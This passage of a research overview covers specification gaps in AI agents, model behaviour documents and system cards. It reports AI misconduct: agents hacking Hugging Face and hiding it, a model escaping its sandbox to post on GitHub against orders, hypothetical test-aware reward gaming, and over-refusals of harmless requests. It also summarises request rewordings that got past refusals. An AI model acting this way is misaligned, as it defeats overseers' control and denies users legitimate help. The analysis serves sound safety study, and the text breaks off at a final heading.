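An agent could avoid a wrong guess by asking the user. In AM-Bench, agents asked for information or permission in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 4.9% when a constraint was missing. This makes sense because an agent without a goal has no obvious next step, whereas nothing prompts it to ask about a rule it has never seen.

The researchers estimated how much answering the agents' questions would have helped by giving each run that asked a question the average result for the complete instruction. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the instruction lacked a goal, but only from zero to 3.2% when it lacked a constraint. Even that second estimate is generous, since it ignores anything forbidden that the agent did before asking.

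The harness strongly affected how often agents asked. Across the incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 3.0% with one called OpenClaw.

In a February 2026 study, agents did get answers. For *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted information from tasks in three benchmarks to make 285 incomplete versions. One original task is to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates, and to put the results in a spreadsheet. The incomplete version names the same files and the spreadsheet's columns but leaves out the calculation.

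An agent might well guess the missing detail from the column headed "Total Earnings". The researchers ran agents on each version several times to find out which gaps mattered. The agents always failed on some versions, sometimes succeeded on others, and reliably filled the gap themselves on the rest.

The agents could question a simulated user, a language model given the deleted information. Another language model judged the questions, so the last three columns below are approximate. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair.

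| Model | Asked, MCP-Atlas | Asked, TheAgentCompany | Asked, SWE-Bench Pro | Asked too much | Asked too little | Poor questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not tested | 15% | 25% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 22% | 25% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 8% | 31% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 38% | 21% | 97% |

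The first three columns give the share of all runs in which the agent asked a question, and the last three give the share of those runs that had each fault. The most common fault was combining several questions into one.

GPT-5.2 asked the most questions. On MCP-Atlas it gained only about half as much per question as the other models did, but on the code repairs its questions raised its success rate (solving the task in at least one of three attempts) from 69% to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked about a code repair. Sonnet 4.5 rarely did, and its questions brought no improvement, but it had the highest success rate without them, at 79%. So asking often is not always a fault, and a model that seldom asks may be good at guessing.

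When agents could ask about missing details, the answers usually recovered only part of the performance lost to incomplete instructions. Opus 4.5 had succeeded on all the MCP-Atlas tasks when the instructions were complete. Its success rate fell to 47% on the incomplete versions, but was 78% when it could ask questions.

Adding a note about the user changed how many questions Sonnet 4.5 asked. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when the note described the user as present and waiting to answer, and 124 when the note described the user as busy and not to be disturbed. The agent's average score improved by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. When to interrupt is also a requirement, and the agent has to guess it if the user doesn't state it.

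Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording can do more harm than leaving a detail out. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of office tasks when they deleted a detail, but on only 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". They suggest that a vague phrase encourages the agent to guess confidently, while an obviously missing detail may prompt it to ask a question. In AM-Bench, however, missing information did more harm than ambiguous information for all three kinds. The results may be compatible, because AM-Bench's ambiguous versions kept some clues that the missing versions removed.

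Newer models have replaced all five that Pu and colleagues tested, so their study is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes agents make than to how often agents make them now.

### Writing down what the program must preserve

Onagh and Nayebi tested whether people get better code when they write a fuller specification first. In their experiment, published in November 2026, 72 people who had taken courses in requirements engineering each used ChatGPT-4o to write one of two short Python programs. One program suggested meeting times within "typical working hours", a phrase the description did not define.

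A third of the participants started work straight away. Another third first filled in a basic template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest used a fuller template that also asked for edge cases, rules for breaking ties, things the program must not do, and invariants (properties that must hold every time the program runs).

Programs written without a template failed an average of 21.5 of the 33 hidden tests, those written from the basic template failed 19.7, and those written from the fuller template failed 11.4. The largest improvement was in tests of invariants, where the failure rate fell from 93% without a template to 31% with the fuller one. A general instruction to be organised evidently helped only a little, and much less than questions about specific kinds of omission. This result fits the case for the older checklists for control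 software.

The fuller template also changed how people judged the result. Participants without a template overestimated their score on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points, while those with the fuller template underestimated theirs by 22, perhaps because it made them more aware of what could go wrong.

There are several reasons for caution:

- Only one of the 72 programs passed every test. The tests included rules that the researchers considered plausible but had not put in the description, so a participant could lose marks for a different but reasonable choice.
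- The simple comparison between the three groups was statistically strong. A more cautious model also found about half as many failures with the fuller template, but this result was no longer significant after a correction for making several comparisons.
- Filling in a long template makes people think about the problem, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the text on the model. Participants with the fuller template mentioned only 60% of what they had written in their prompts.
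- ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might guess more of the missing rules.

The benefit was also less clear once the requirements changed. After the first version, the researchers added a rule, such as no meetings starting after 15:00 on Fridays. Four of the 24 programs from the fuller template then failed at something that had worked before, as did two of the 24 in each of the other groups. These numbers are too small to show a real difference.

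### Details that lead a model astray

More detail can also make the code worse. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on altered descriptions of programming problems. One alteration removed a single constraint, and another replaced precise words with vaguer ones.

Removing a constraint lowered the share of correct programs by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, where each problem has only a short description, but by only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. The contest problems repeat much of their information across the description, the list of constraints and the worked examples, so a model can often recover the missing constraint.

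The small average change on LiveCodeBench also combined gains and losses. With vaguer wording, about as many programs went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Across the two alterations, results on 47 problems improved for at least two models and got worse for none.

They think a detail can lead a model to reproduce the memorised solution to a familiar problem, even when it doesn't fit the new one. One contest problem asks for the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. The answer is twice the total length of the roads, minus the longest path through the network. When the description limited the length of each road, the model subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest path, and got 14 where the answer was 11. Without the limit, it used the right formula. The model solved another problem after the researchers replaced several words with more neutral ones,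 including "currency" with "resource". They think the financial term had led the model to work through a chain of exchanges backwards.

The researchers knew which programs had improved before they looked for the reason, so hindsight may have shaped these explanations. They also selected the 47 problems because results on them had improved, and with 1,055 problems and ten models, some would improve by chance. Akli and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

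Even if the explanation is right, it does not show that models can do without a requirement they need. A correct program for the road problem works whether or not the description limits the length of a road. The study is evidence against the idea that a longer specification is always safer. It also suggests that stating an important requirement in more than one form, such as a rule and an example, offers some protection if one is lost.

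### Why repeated agreement is weak evidence

Some tools check whether an instruction is clear by giving it to a model several times and comparing the answers. They question the user only if the answers differ. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that this method misses many gaps because a model often interprets the instruction the same way each time.

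One problem in a July 2026 study is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The description does not define "maximum" for such a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number.

In one study, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs for every problem in deliberately underspecified versions of MBPP, a set of short Python problems. When run on the same inputs, all ten of a model's programs behaved identically for 50% to 73% of the problems, depending on the model and the kind of gap. For 23% to 55% of the problems, the programs agreed and were all wrong, compared with 10% to 16% for the original descriptions. On contest problems, agreement on a wrong answer was already common with the original descriptions, and underspecification did not make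 it more common.

"Wrong" here means failing the benchmark's tests, which can be harsh. Many people would also read "maximum value" as the largest number of any kind. But a user who wanted something else would get no warning.

Richter and Papadakis then simulated a tool that asks a question only when the model's programs disagree. Across five sets of underspecified problems, it returned a wrong program without asking anything in 11% to 50% of cases. When it did ask, the question was about a difference between the programs, so it didn't address any deeper misunderstanding that they all shared.

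Generating more programs helps but costs more. To be 95% confident that the chance of another reading is below 1%, a tool would need about 300 programs per problem. For the 378 MBPP problems, this would cost an estimated $391 with Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten programs per problem. People can also compare programs from different models, which may differ where programs from a single model do not.

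She and her colleagues instead check the agent's proposed action, using a program called ProvenanceGuard that examines each tool call before it runs. The program searches the user's request, the tool's documentation and the agent's earlier actions for evidence supporting the choice of tool and the values given to it. It also checks whether the request could reasonably mean something else. If the action fails any check, the program can block it and ask the user.

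On one benchmark, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of the cases in which an agent had departed from the user's intent, while a language model that simply judged each action missed 44.3%. On a second benchmark, ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7% and the language model missed 32.4%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted 13.0% of the runs that were going well on the second benchmark, compared with 31.2% for the language model. But ProvenanceGuard relies on a language model too, which could interpret the request the same way the agent did. It may also miss an unstated constraint, because a request can seem to support an action that the user would have forbidden.

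## Published rules for language models and the cases they do not settle

When a user's instruction leaves something open, a language model may fall back on rules that its developer wrote for all conversations. Several developers publish these rules in a behaviour document. OpenAI has the Model Spec, Anthropic has a constitution, and Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. Users can ask a language model about almost anything, so these documents have to cover far more situations than the specification of a turnstile or a guidance unit.

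### How developers use behaviour documents

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company writes the Spec mainly for people, including its own staff, users and policymakers. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave but leaves out most of the methods for producing that behaviour. OpenAI usually writes it up to three months ahead of what its models can do, so a model that doesn't match the Spec may only show that training has not caught up.

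Developers also use such documents in training, and *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, then is trained further using a model's judgements of which answers fit those principles. Another method breaks a document into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains profanity", and scores each answer against them. A third trains the model to reason through the relevant rules before it answers. With any of these methods, a vague sentence in the document can lead training to reward different behaviour in similar cases.

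A model can break even a clearly written rule, because it doesn't execute the rules as a computer executes a program. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Breaking a clear rule is similar to an implementation error.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announces a set of test scenarios that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. The set covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved over time, but notes that older models are at a slight disadvantage because the test holds them to newer policies.

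### What each document offers when no rule fits

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists "Maximizing helpfulness and freedom for our users" as its first principle and "Minimizing harm" as its second. These can conflict, so OpenAI gives every rule and instruction a level of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, which are in the top two levels, so the model should refuse to help someone make a bomb. Most other rules are defaults. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to "roast" them.

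OpenAI gives worked examples and lists of considerations for cases that the levels do not settle. For instance, an agent deciding how to carry out a task should prefer reversible steps and avoid unpleasant surprises, but weigh this against finishing quickly. If the wording is still ambiguous, OpenAI wants readers to return to the general goals at the start of the document.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". It explains the reasons behind its guidance so that its model Claude can apply them to new cases, and where the text is unclear, it wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent. The constitution also includes a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties.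 These constraints can't conflict with one another, because each forbids something and Claude can satisfy them all by refusing.

Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct for AI models starts from the premise that "People matter more than AI". Tom's Guide's *People matter more than AI* reports that a model must accept correction and shutdown, stay within the scope that people have authorised, and fail a task rather than break the rules to finish it. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, points to a July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done. Microsoft asked for six weeks of public comment before using the code in training. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI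 models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the code will guide model development from 2027.

Failing the task is a clear answer when every way of finishing breaks a rule, but it is less useful when a model can't tell whether a rule applies. The limit on scope rules out anything that nobody authorised, but it doesn't fully resolve this uncertainty because people rarely list everything they authorise. An agent told to book a flight still has to decide whether that includes paying for a suitcase. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise the company's equivalent rule as accepting "explicit or implicit agreement", which is more practical but requires the agent to judge what the user implied.

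Microsoft left some questions open on purpose, including how a model should interact with someone in a sensitive state. This makes a known gap visible to others, as Jackson and Zave did with their note about the turnstile's double lock signal.

### A stress test with 300,000 conflicts

Zhang and colleagues looked for gaps that the developers had not marked. They started from 3,307 values that earlier researchers identified in real conversations with Claude, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write a user's request that set the two values in each pair against each other. The models also wrote two more versions of each request, one leaning towards each value. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios, and they kept about 300,000 that were different enough from one another.

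In one scenario, "task adherence" conflicts with "business optimization". A user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph without caveats, promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs.

Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each of the two values in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then matched each model's answer to a point on that scale. The standard deviation of the twelve numbers measures how widely the answers spread, and the scenario's disagreement score is the larger of its two standard deviations.

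A disagreement score of 1.5 or more counted as high. If six models score 5 and six score 2, the disagreement score is exactly 1.5. If eleven score 3 and one scores 6, it is only about 0.8, so one moderately unusual answer isn't enough. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

The researchers then checked whether disagreement pointed to faults in a specification. They used OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025, then the only detailed one available to the public. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the whole document and judged whether the answers from OpenAI's five models complied with it. The researchers flagged an answer if most judges found it non-compliant or could not tell. Each column below comes from 1,000 scenarios.

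| Result for OpenAI's five models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five passed | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues report that violations were 5 to 13 times as frequent where models disagreed. This range applies only to the last row, where the judges flagged all five models. The lower end comes from comparing 5.1% with 1.1%, a factor of 4.6. The upper end comes from a separate comparison of the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most (9.7%) and least (0.7%).

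This measure makes sense because if five models give very different answers and the document is clear, at least one of them should happen to comply. If all five fail, perhaps no answer could have passed. But contested requests may also be harder, so that every model makes a mistake. A more direct test would be to have people try to write a compliant answer to each request. Even in the group with the most disagreement, at least one model passed in about 90% of scenarios.

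The judges were also unreliable. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% while the other two flagged about 36%. This affects the percentages more than the comparison between groups, unless the judges make more mistakes on contested requests, which seems likely.

The test doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use, because the researchers built every scenario to contain one. Forcing a model to choose can also make its priorities look firmer than they are. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models choose between abstract values and between actions in dilemmas. When the models could also answer "depends", many did so most of the time, and how well their stated values matched their choices varied greatly with the options they were given. The models in Zhang's test wrote free answers, so they could hedge,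 although many of the requests pressed them not to.

### Contradiction, ambiguity and lack of detail

One scenario shows how a sentence can be ambiguous without anyone noticing. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. An OpenAI model outlined other topics in detail and mentioned the value of a well-rounded education.

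The judge from OpenAI, o3, passed this answer on the grounds that the request was permissible, nothing in the outline was false, and the remark about a well-rounded education was a gentle enough warning. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because the Model Spec calls for factual accuracy and the answer deliberately left out two well-established theories. Both judges relied on the text of the Model Spec, but they disagreed about whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate, which the text did not settle.

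OpenAI could settle this by adding a short rule that the assistant may leave out topics on request, but must warn the user if this could defeat the user's stated purpose. The judges would then only have to check whether the answer warned the parent that skipping evolution could leave the children badly prepared for college biology.

A contradiction is harder to repair, because complying with one rule means breaking another. Zhang and colleagues found many requests for information that had legitimate uses in research but also carried some risk. Refusing these requests broke the rule to "assume best intentions", and answering them broke the safety rules. Levels of authority don't resolve the conflict when both rules are at the same level. But the researchers also point out that the document's list of restricted content did not mention these risks. On a strict reading, the safety rules would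 therefore not apply, and the fault would be an omission from the list.

Rules lack detail when very different answers all comply with them. A user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the rules, since a developer may reasonably want to rule out bad answers without ranking the acceptable ones.

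Where the document did not settle a case, models tended to behave like others from the same company. Claude models, for example, put more weight on ethical responsibility, and OpenAI models put more on efficiency. A user who switches models will notice the biggest change in these cases.

Disagreement also exposed plain mistakes. When an undecided voter asked for a one-sided recommendation, GPT-4.1 named Joe Biden and Grok 4 named Kamala Harris. Some larger models refused a harmless programming request because it contained the word "unsafe", a standard term in Rust. More rules would probably not have prevented either mistake.

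The method can miss faults when the models agree, as Richter and Papadakis found with programs. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the refusals conflict with the rule that no topic is off limits, and they compare the essay to a business plan for a tobacco company, which the Model Spec approves in one of its examples. The comparison is weak because a business plan can be entirely true and this essay could not, but the models' agreement still doesn't show that the Model Spec was clear.

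### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI revised the Model Spec at least four times between the version that Zhang and colleagues tested and late August 2026:

- In September 2025 it separated the root and system levels, which had previously shared the same authority, and added rules for agents on scope and side effects. It also asked models to give as much safe help as possible when they decline part of a request.
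- In October 2025 it extended its guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania, and added a section on emotional reliance on the assistant.
- In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18.
- In August 2026 it clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises, and removed advice that newer models no longer needed.

The September change to refusals fits the self-defence example well, but OpenAI made it a month before the stress test appeared. The August change may help with requests like the vaccine essay. OpenAI attributes its revisions to public feedback, internal testing and new products, and its release notes don't mention the study. OpenAI has announced the retirement of all five tested models from ChatGPT, so it would take a new test to show whether the same conflicts remain.

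### Tracing and testing claims in system cards

Developers also publish system cards, which report how they tested a particular model and what they found. The claims in a system card imply requirements, even though it isn't a behaviour document. If a company reports that a model leaks less personal information than the last one, the company presumably wanted to reduce those leaks.

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues worked backwards from the claims in OpenAI's August 2025 system card to the requirements behind them. Two of them collected claims and inferred a requirement from each, and a third helped settle disagreements in about ten hours of meetings. They found 74 claims and 22 implicit requirements.

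Twenty-nine claims supported the requirement that GPT-5 have little or no ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. Only one supported the requirement that it be fair, a score on a benchmark for biased answers, and the card did not define fairness. Seven of the 22 requirements only compared GPT-5 with earlier models, so a model could satisfy all seven and still be unsafe if its predecessors were unsafe.

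Another requirement concerned users who become emotionally dependent on the model. The card promised further research but specified no testable behaviour. In the same month, a lawsuit accused OpenAI of negligence, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, to take his own life. OpenAI acknowledged that its systems sometimes did not "behave as intended in sensitive situations". This describes departures from what OpenAI intended, yet two months later the company also expanded its written guidance.

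Khuu and colleagues inferred the 22 requirements, and OpenAI may have had more precise ones internally. At least one inference, that GPT-5 should maximise its ability to improve itself within a defined scope, looks doubtful because OpenAI's risk framework tracks that ability as a danger. The researchers accept that they would need to interview the people who wrote the card.

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, tested system-card claims with a method they call LEST. They took 56 claims about self-harm, violence and bias from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only 29 could be tested by sending prompts to the model. Most of the rest concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat. An existing set of harmful requests contained a suitable prompt for 17 of the 29, so a benchmark can cover the same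 subject as a claim without testing it.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. The researchers then reworded the requests in seven ways, making 1,836 variants, and looked for cases where a model refused the original but complied with the variant. Automatic classifiers reported 312 such cases, but when people checked them, only 19 variants both kept the harmful intent and received real help. Those 19 contradicted six of the nine claims for which a refusal was the right test.

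This is a reason for caution about studies that rely on AI judges alone, including the stress test of the Model Spec. Three judges voting on whether responses comply with a written document may still do better than a classifier that looks for refusals.

People can also disagree about what a claim covers. Anthropic reported in its card that Claude Opus 4.8 did not produce "unfair or stereotyped outputs" on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about bias. Moshood and colleagues treated this as a general promise. As a counterexample, they cite Claude's refusal to list slurs that the user could "use against black people", when it did list some after being asked which slurs "will be used against asian-american people". But the second request also left out the user's stated wish to use the slurs, and Claude presented its answer as useful for education or moderation. Neither the claim nor the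 test is precise enough to settle whether this is a counterexample.

### Contracts that leave things out

Lawyers and economists have long faced the same problem with contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that no contract can cover every contingency, because people can't foresee them all and writing them down costs too much. Contracts still work because people fill the gaps from shared norms, and courts supply missing terms when the parties disagree. The paper gives the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot may knock the vase over because the reward doesn't mention vases, while a human worker would walk around it without being told.

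The part about norms applies better now than it did in 2018, because language models have learned a great deal about human expectations from text. A current model would know that people don't want their vases broken. But a model may know a norm and still not act on it, as the mismatch between models' stated values and their choices suggests. There also isn't always a single norm to find, since people disagree about questions such as the home-school curriculum.

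The comparison with courts fits less well, because a court is independent of both parties and can order one to compensate the other. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law to settle unforeseen cases, but OpenAI writes the rules, interprets them and decides when to change them. Users can complain, and public comment has led to revisions, but the Model Spec provides no appeal to anyone outside the company. Users can sue under ordinary law, as Raine's family did, but lawsuits are slow and come after the harm.

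A model that misjudges an unwritten term may repeat the mistake in millions of conversations, whereas a worker who does so usually spoils one job. If somebody notices the mistake, the developer can correct every copy of the model at once.

### More rules or more judgement

OpenAI gives several reasons for writing rules even as models become more capable. Intelligence helps a model solve mathematical problems, but it does not determine how to trade one value against another when people disagree. Written rules also let outsiders object to specific choices and tell whether a surprising answer was intended. The work on system cards supports this, since nobody can test whether a model is "fair" until someone defines the word.

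Each new rule can also conflict with the existing ones. Fifty rules form 1,225 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of possible conflicts. Most pairs will never matter, but somebody has to find the ones that do. The stress test used 150,000 pairs of values, less than 3% of the pairs its list allowed.

Prohibitions are easier to combine because a model can satisfy them all by refusing, which is one attraction of Microsoft's approach and of Anthropic's hard constraints. The drawback is unhelpful refusals. Three Claude models in the stress test would not simply write a short sorting program, because the user needed it for homework. Stopping or refusing can also do harm, such as when an agent stops halfway through moving a company's files or when a person in distress needs an answer.

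Anthropic objects that rigid rules can teach a model the wrong lesson. A model that always had to recommend professional help when someone discussed their feelings, even when this did the person no good, might learn to protect itself instead of caring about the user. This is plausible, since OpenAI also warns that training can generalise in unintended ways, but the same could happen to a model trained to use its judgement. That failure would be harder to detect because the model would not have broken a rule.

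Writing down a ranking of priorities is evidently not enough by itself to make a model follow it. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own ranking of 16 values as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. The results were inconsistent, and Claude models followed their stated values less closely than before. Training on a ranking may work better than adding one to a prompt.

The balance between fixed rules and judgement should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A fixed rule makes sense where one wrong answer could be catastrophic and the forbidden act is easy to recognise, as with weapons. If a model misjudges the tone of a letter, the user just has to send one more message. Agents fall in between because deleting a file may be trivial or disastrous. A rule that requires reversible steps gives people time to correct a bad judgement.

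## The dispute over treating AI misalignment as specification errors

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intend. Yoav Hollander, an engineer who spent decades testing chips and self-driving cars, thinks that many cases of misalignment are specification errors and that engineers already have a good method for finding them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing long specifications will do little to make the most capable future systems safe.

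Hollander has a commercial interest in the answer. He is a founder of Foretellix, which sells tools for testing autonomous vehicles, and he helped invent the method he recommends.

### Hollander's claim

In *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) argues that specification errors are obvious once someone has found them, but nobody can list them all beforehand. In one of his examples, a chatbot stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users tended to express more negativity than Americans. Presumably nobody had thought to require that it keep speaking the language.

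In *When is misalignment just a bug?* (Foretellix, 2026), Hollander describes six ways an imaginary medical AI could go wrong. In the simplest, it marks borderline symptoms as "resolved" because this earns a higher reward in training and nobody has told it not to. In the worst, it has a hidden aim and behaves well only when it recognises a test. Hollander argues that most failures seen so far are closer to the first kind, and that developers can often fix them by improving the specification.

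Hollander also writes that specification errors do far more damage than ordinary implementation errors, but he bases this on his experience and gives no counts. In the highest count, Britain's Health and Safety Executive attributed only 44% of past failures to inadequate specifications. Hindsight bias is also a concern with errors that are obvious only once found.

### The delivery robot that stood still

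Hollander's example from his own field is a delivery robot that blocked a wheelchair user by standing still. He wrote in 2025 that "probably nobody thought" a robot doing nothing could be unsafe, and repeated the claim in 2026 without the "probably".

The wheelchair user was Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh. On 21 October 2019 she was crossing a street towards a kerb ramp where a Starship Technologies food delivery robot was standing. According to her account on the website of NCDJ, a centre for disability journalism, the robot did not move as the walk signal ended, and she was still in the street when the traffic light turned green. She squeezed past it.

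News reports from that week make the example less convincing. In The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019), a Starship spokesman says the robots were meant to wait behind the ramp and blames a mapping error at that junction. If he is right, the company had the right requirement and the robot failed to meet it because of a bad map, which is closer to an implementation error. But he said this after the incident, so it doesn't show that anyone had written the requirement down beforehand.

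The city had considered the general danger. Martines (2019), in *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard*, quotes a city official who said that Pittsburgh had been "explicitly concerned" about wheelchair users. The city therefore made Starship meet accessibility groups before issuing a permit. Another wheelchair user told Martines that she had once been stuck behind a Starship robot on a ramp for three traffic light cycles.

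Starship later withdrew its apology. The company said its video showed Ackerman passing the robot without stopping, according to The Pitt News' *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident* (2019). She replied that she had to change her path and that the robot should not have been there. Starship corrected its map of the junction. Moss reports in *Food robot testing has resumed* that testing restarted that Friday under human supervision. Ackerman doubted that a robot could wait anywhere near a crossing without causing this kind of problem. Even people who know about the danger may therefore find it hard to write a good rule.

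A more recent incident provides somewhat better support for Hollander's point about standing still. CBS News' *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision* (2025) describes a robot from another company, Serve Robotics, that cut in front of a man on a mobility scooter and stopped. The company said its software was supposed to give way to pedestrians but had done the opposite. It also described a full stop as the robot's "fail safe state". The man said he would have fallen if he had been on crutches.

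### How coverage-driven verification works

Hollander's method for finding such errors is coverage-driven verification, which chip designers use widely and developers of self-driving cars have adopted. For a self-driving car, it has five steps:

1. **Choose the dimensions.** Engineers list the ways in which situations can vary, such as the weather, the type of road, what other drivers do, and which parts of the car have failed.
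2. **Generate combinations.** A program picks a value for each dimension at random and builds a simulated scenario from them, such as a van cutting in on a wet, curved road while one camera is broken.
3. **Check the behaviour.** Other programs examine each run for collisions and illegal driving, and also for warning signs such as a near miss.
4. **Record what the tests covered.** A table shows how often the tests reached each combination and how often the car failed there.
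5. **Revise.** Engineers direct more tests at thinly covered areas and at places where failures cluster. If a failure reveals a situation that nobody had considered, they add a requirement, a new check and perhaps a new dimension.

Engineers don't try to test every combination. Ten dimensions with five values each give nearly 10 million combinations, but only 1,125 pairs of values. Each run covers 45 of those pairs, so 300 random runs would almost certainly cover them all. Those runs would find most faults that depend on two conditions together, provided the faults show up reliably, but could easily miss a fault that depends on four.

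For a language model, the dimensions might include the agent's role, who gave the instruction, and whether the action can be undone. In a table Hollander invented as an example, an AI chief executive fails in only 0.5% of tests where it could profit from bad behaviour. But the tests had reached only 23% of their target for that combination of role and incentive, so the low failure rate is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems.

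Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026) extends the method to training. Developers would return to a saved version of the model from before a fault appeared, try a different remedy, and test it under the kind of training pressure that caused the fault. They would repeat this until a remedy worked. Hollander acknowledges that AI companies already find failures, retrain and test again. He wants to add the table, which would also show what nobody had tested. Retraining from an earlier version can be slow and expensive, so he suggests cheaper approximations for the early attempts.

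### An empty cell in the medical example

One of the six medical failures shows why the table matters. The system takes great care when a doctor is present but cuts corners when it works alone. In its training cases, the doctor was usually there because the patient was seriously ill. Suppose that the system learned from 1,000 cases, divided as follows (the numbers are invented for illustration):

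| | Doctor present | No doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Severe case | 490 | 0 |
| Mild case | 10 | 500 |

The developers want the system to take extra care when a case is severe. The rule "take extra care when a doctor is present" gives the right answer in 990 of the 1,000 training cases. The rule "take extra care when the case is severe and a doctor is present" is right in all 1,000, so nothing in the training data favours the intended rule over it. Both wrong rules fail in severe cases with no doctor present. The training data contains no such cases, and no doctor is there to notice the mistake.

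Tests drawn from the same records would have the same gap, so the system could pass them all. The table shows the gap before anyone is harmed. Engineers can then simulate severe cases with no doctor and, if the system fails, add some of those cases to its training.

But this works only if somebody thought to record whether a doctor was present. Without that column, the table would show 490 severe cases and 510 mild ones, and nothing would appear to be missing. Engineers therefore have to think of the right dimensions instead of the right situations. This is an improvement, because a few dimensions cover many situations, but engineers can still overlook a dimension. Hollander accepts that some specification errors can't be found until someone adds one.

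The example also fits his method better than his claim about specifications. He stipulates that the reward was correct and the training cases were at fault. If the developers had written that severe cases need extra care, the specification was also correct.

The same is true of an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026. The company had told an internal model to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted on GitHub. Hollander points out that OpenAI's Model Spec already gave the company's instruction priority. In OpenAI's public tests for the Model Spec, he found 47 prompts for the general rule about whose instructions come first, but none for the clause on when material from a tool can carry a user's authority.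 OpenAI says it measures agents' behaviour with internal tests, which outsiders can't examine. The incident counts against the idea that misalignment comes from unwritten requirements, but supports Hollander's case for recording which requirements the tests have covered.

### Achiam's specification and Byrnes's objection

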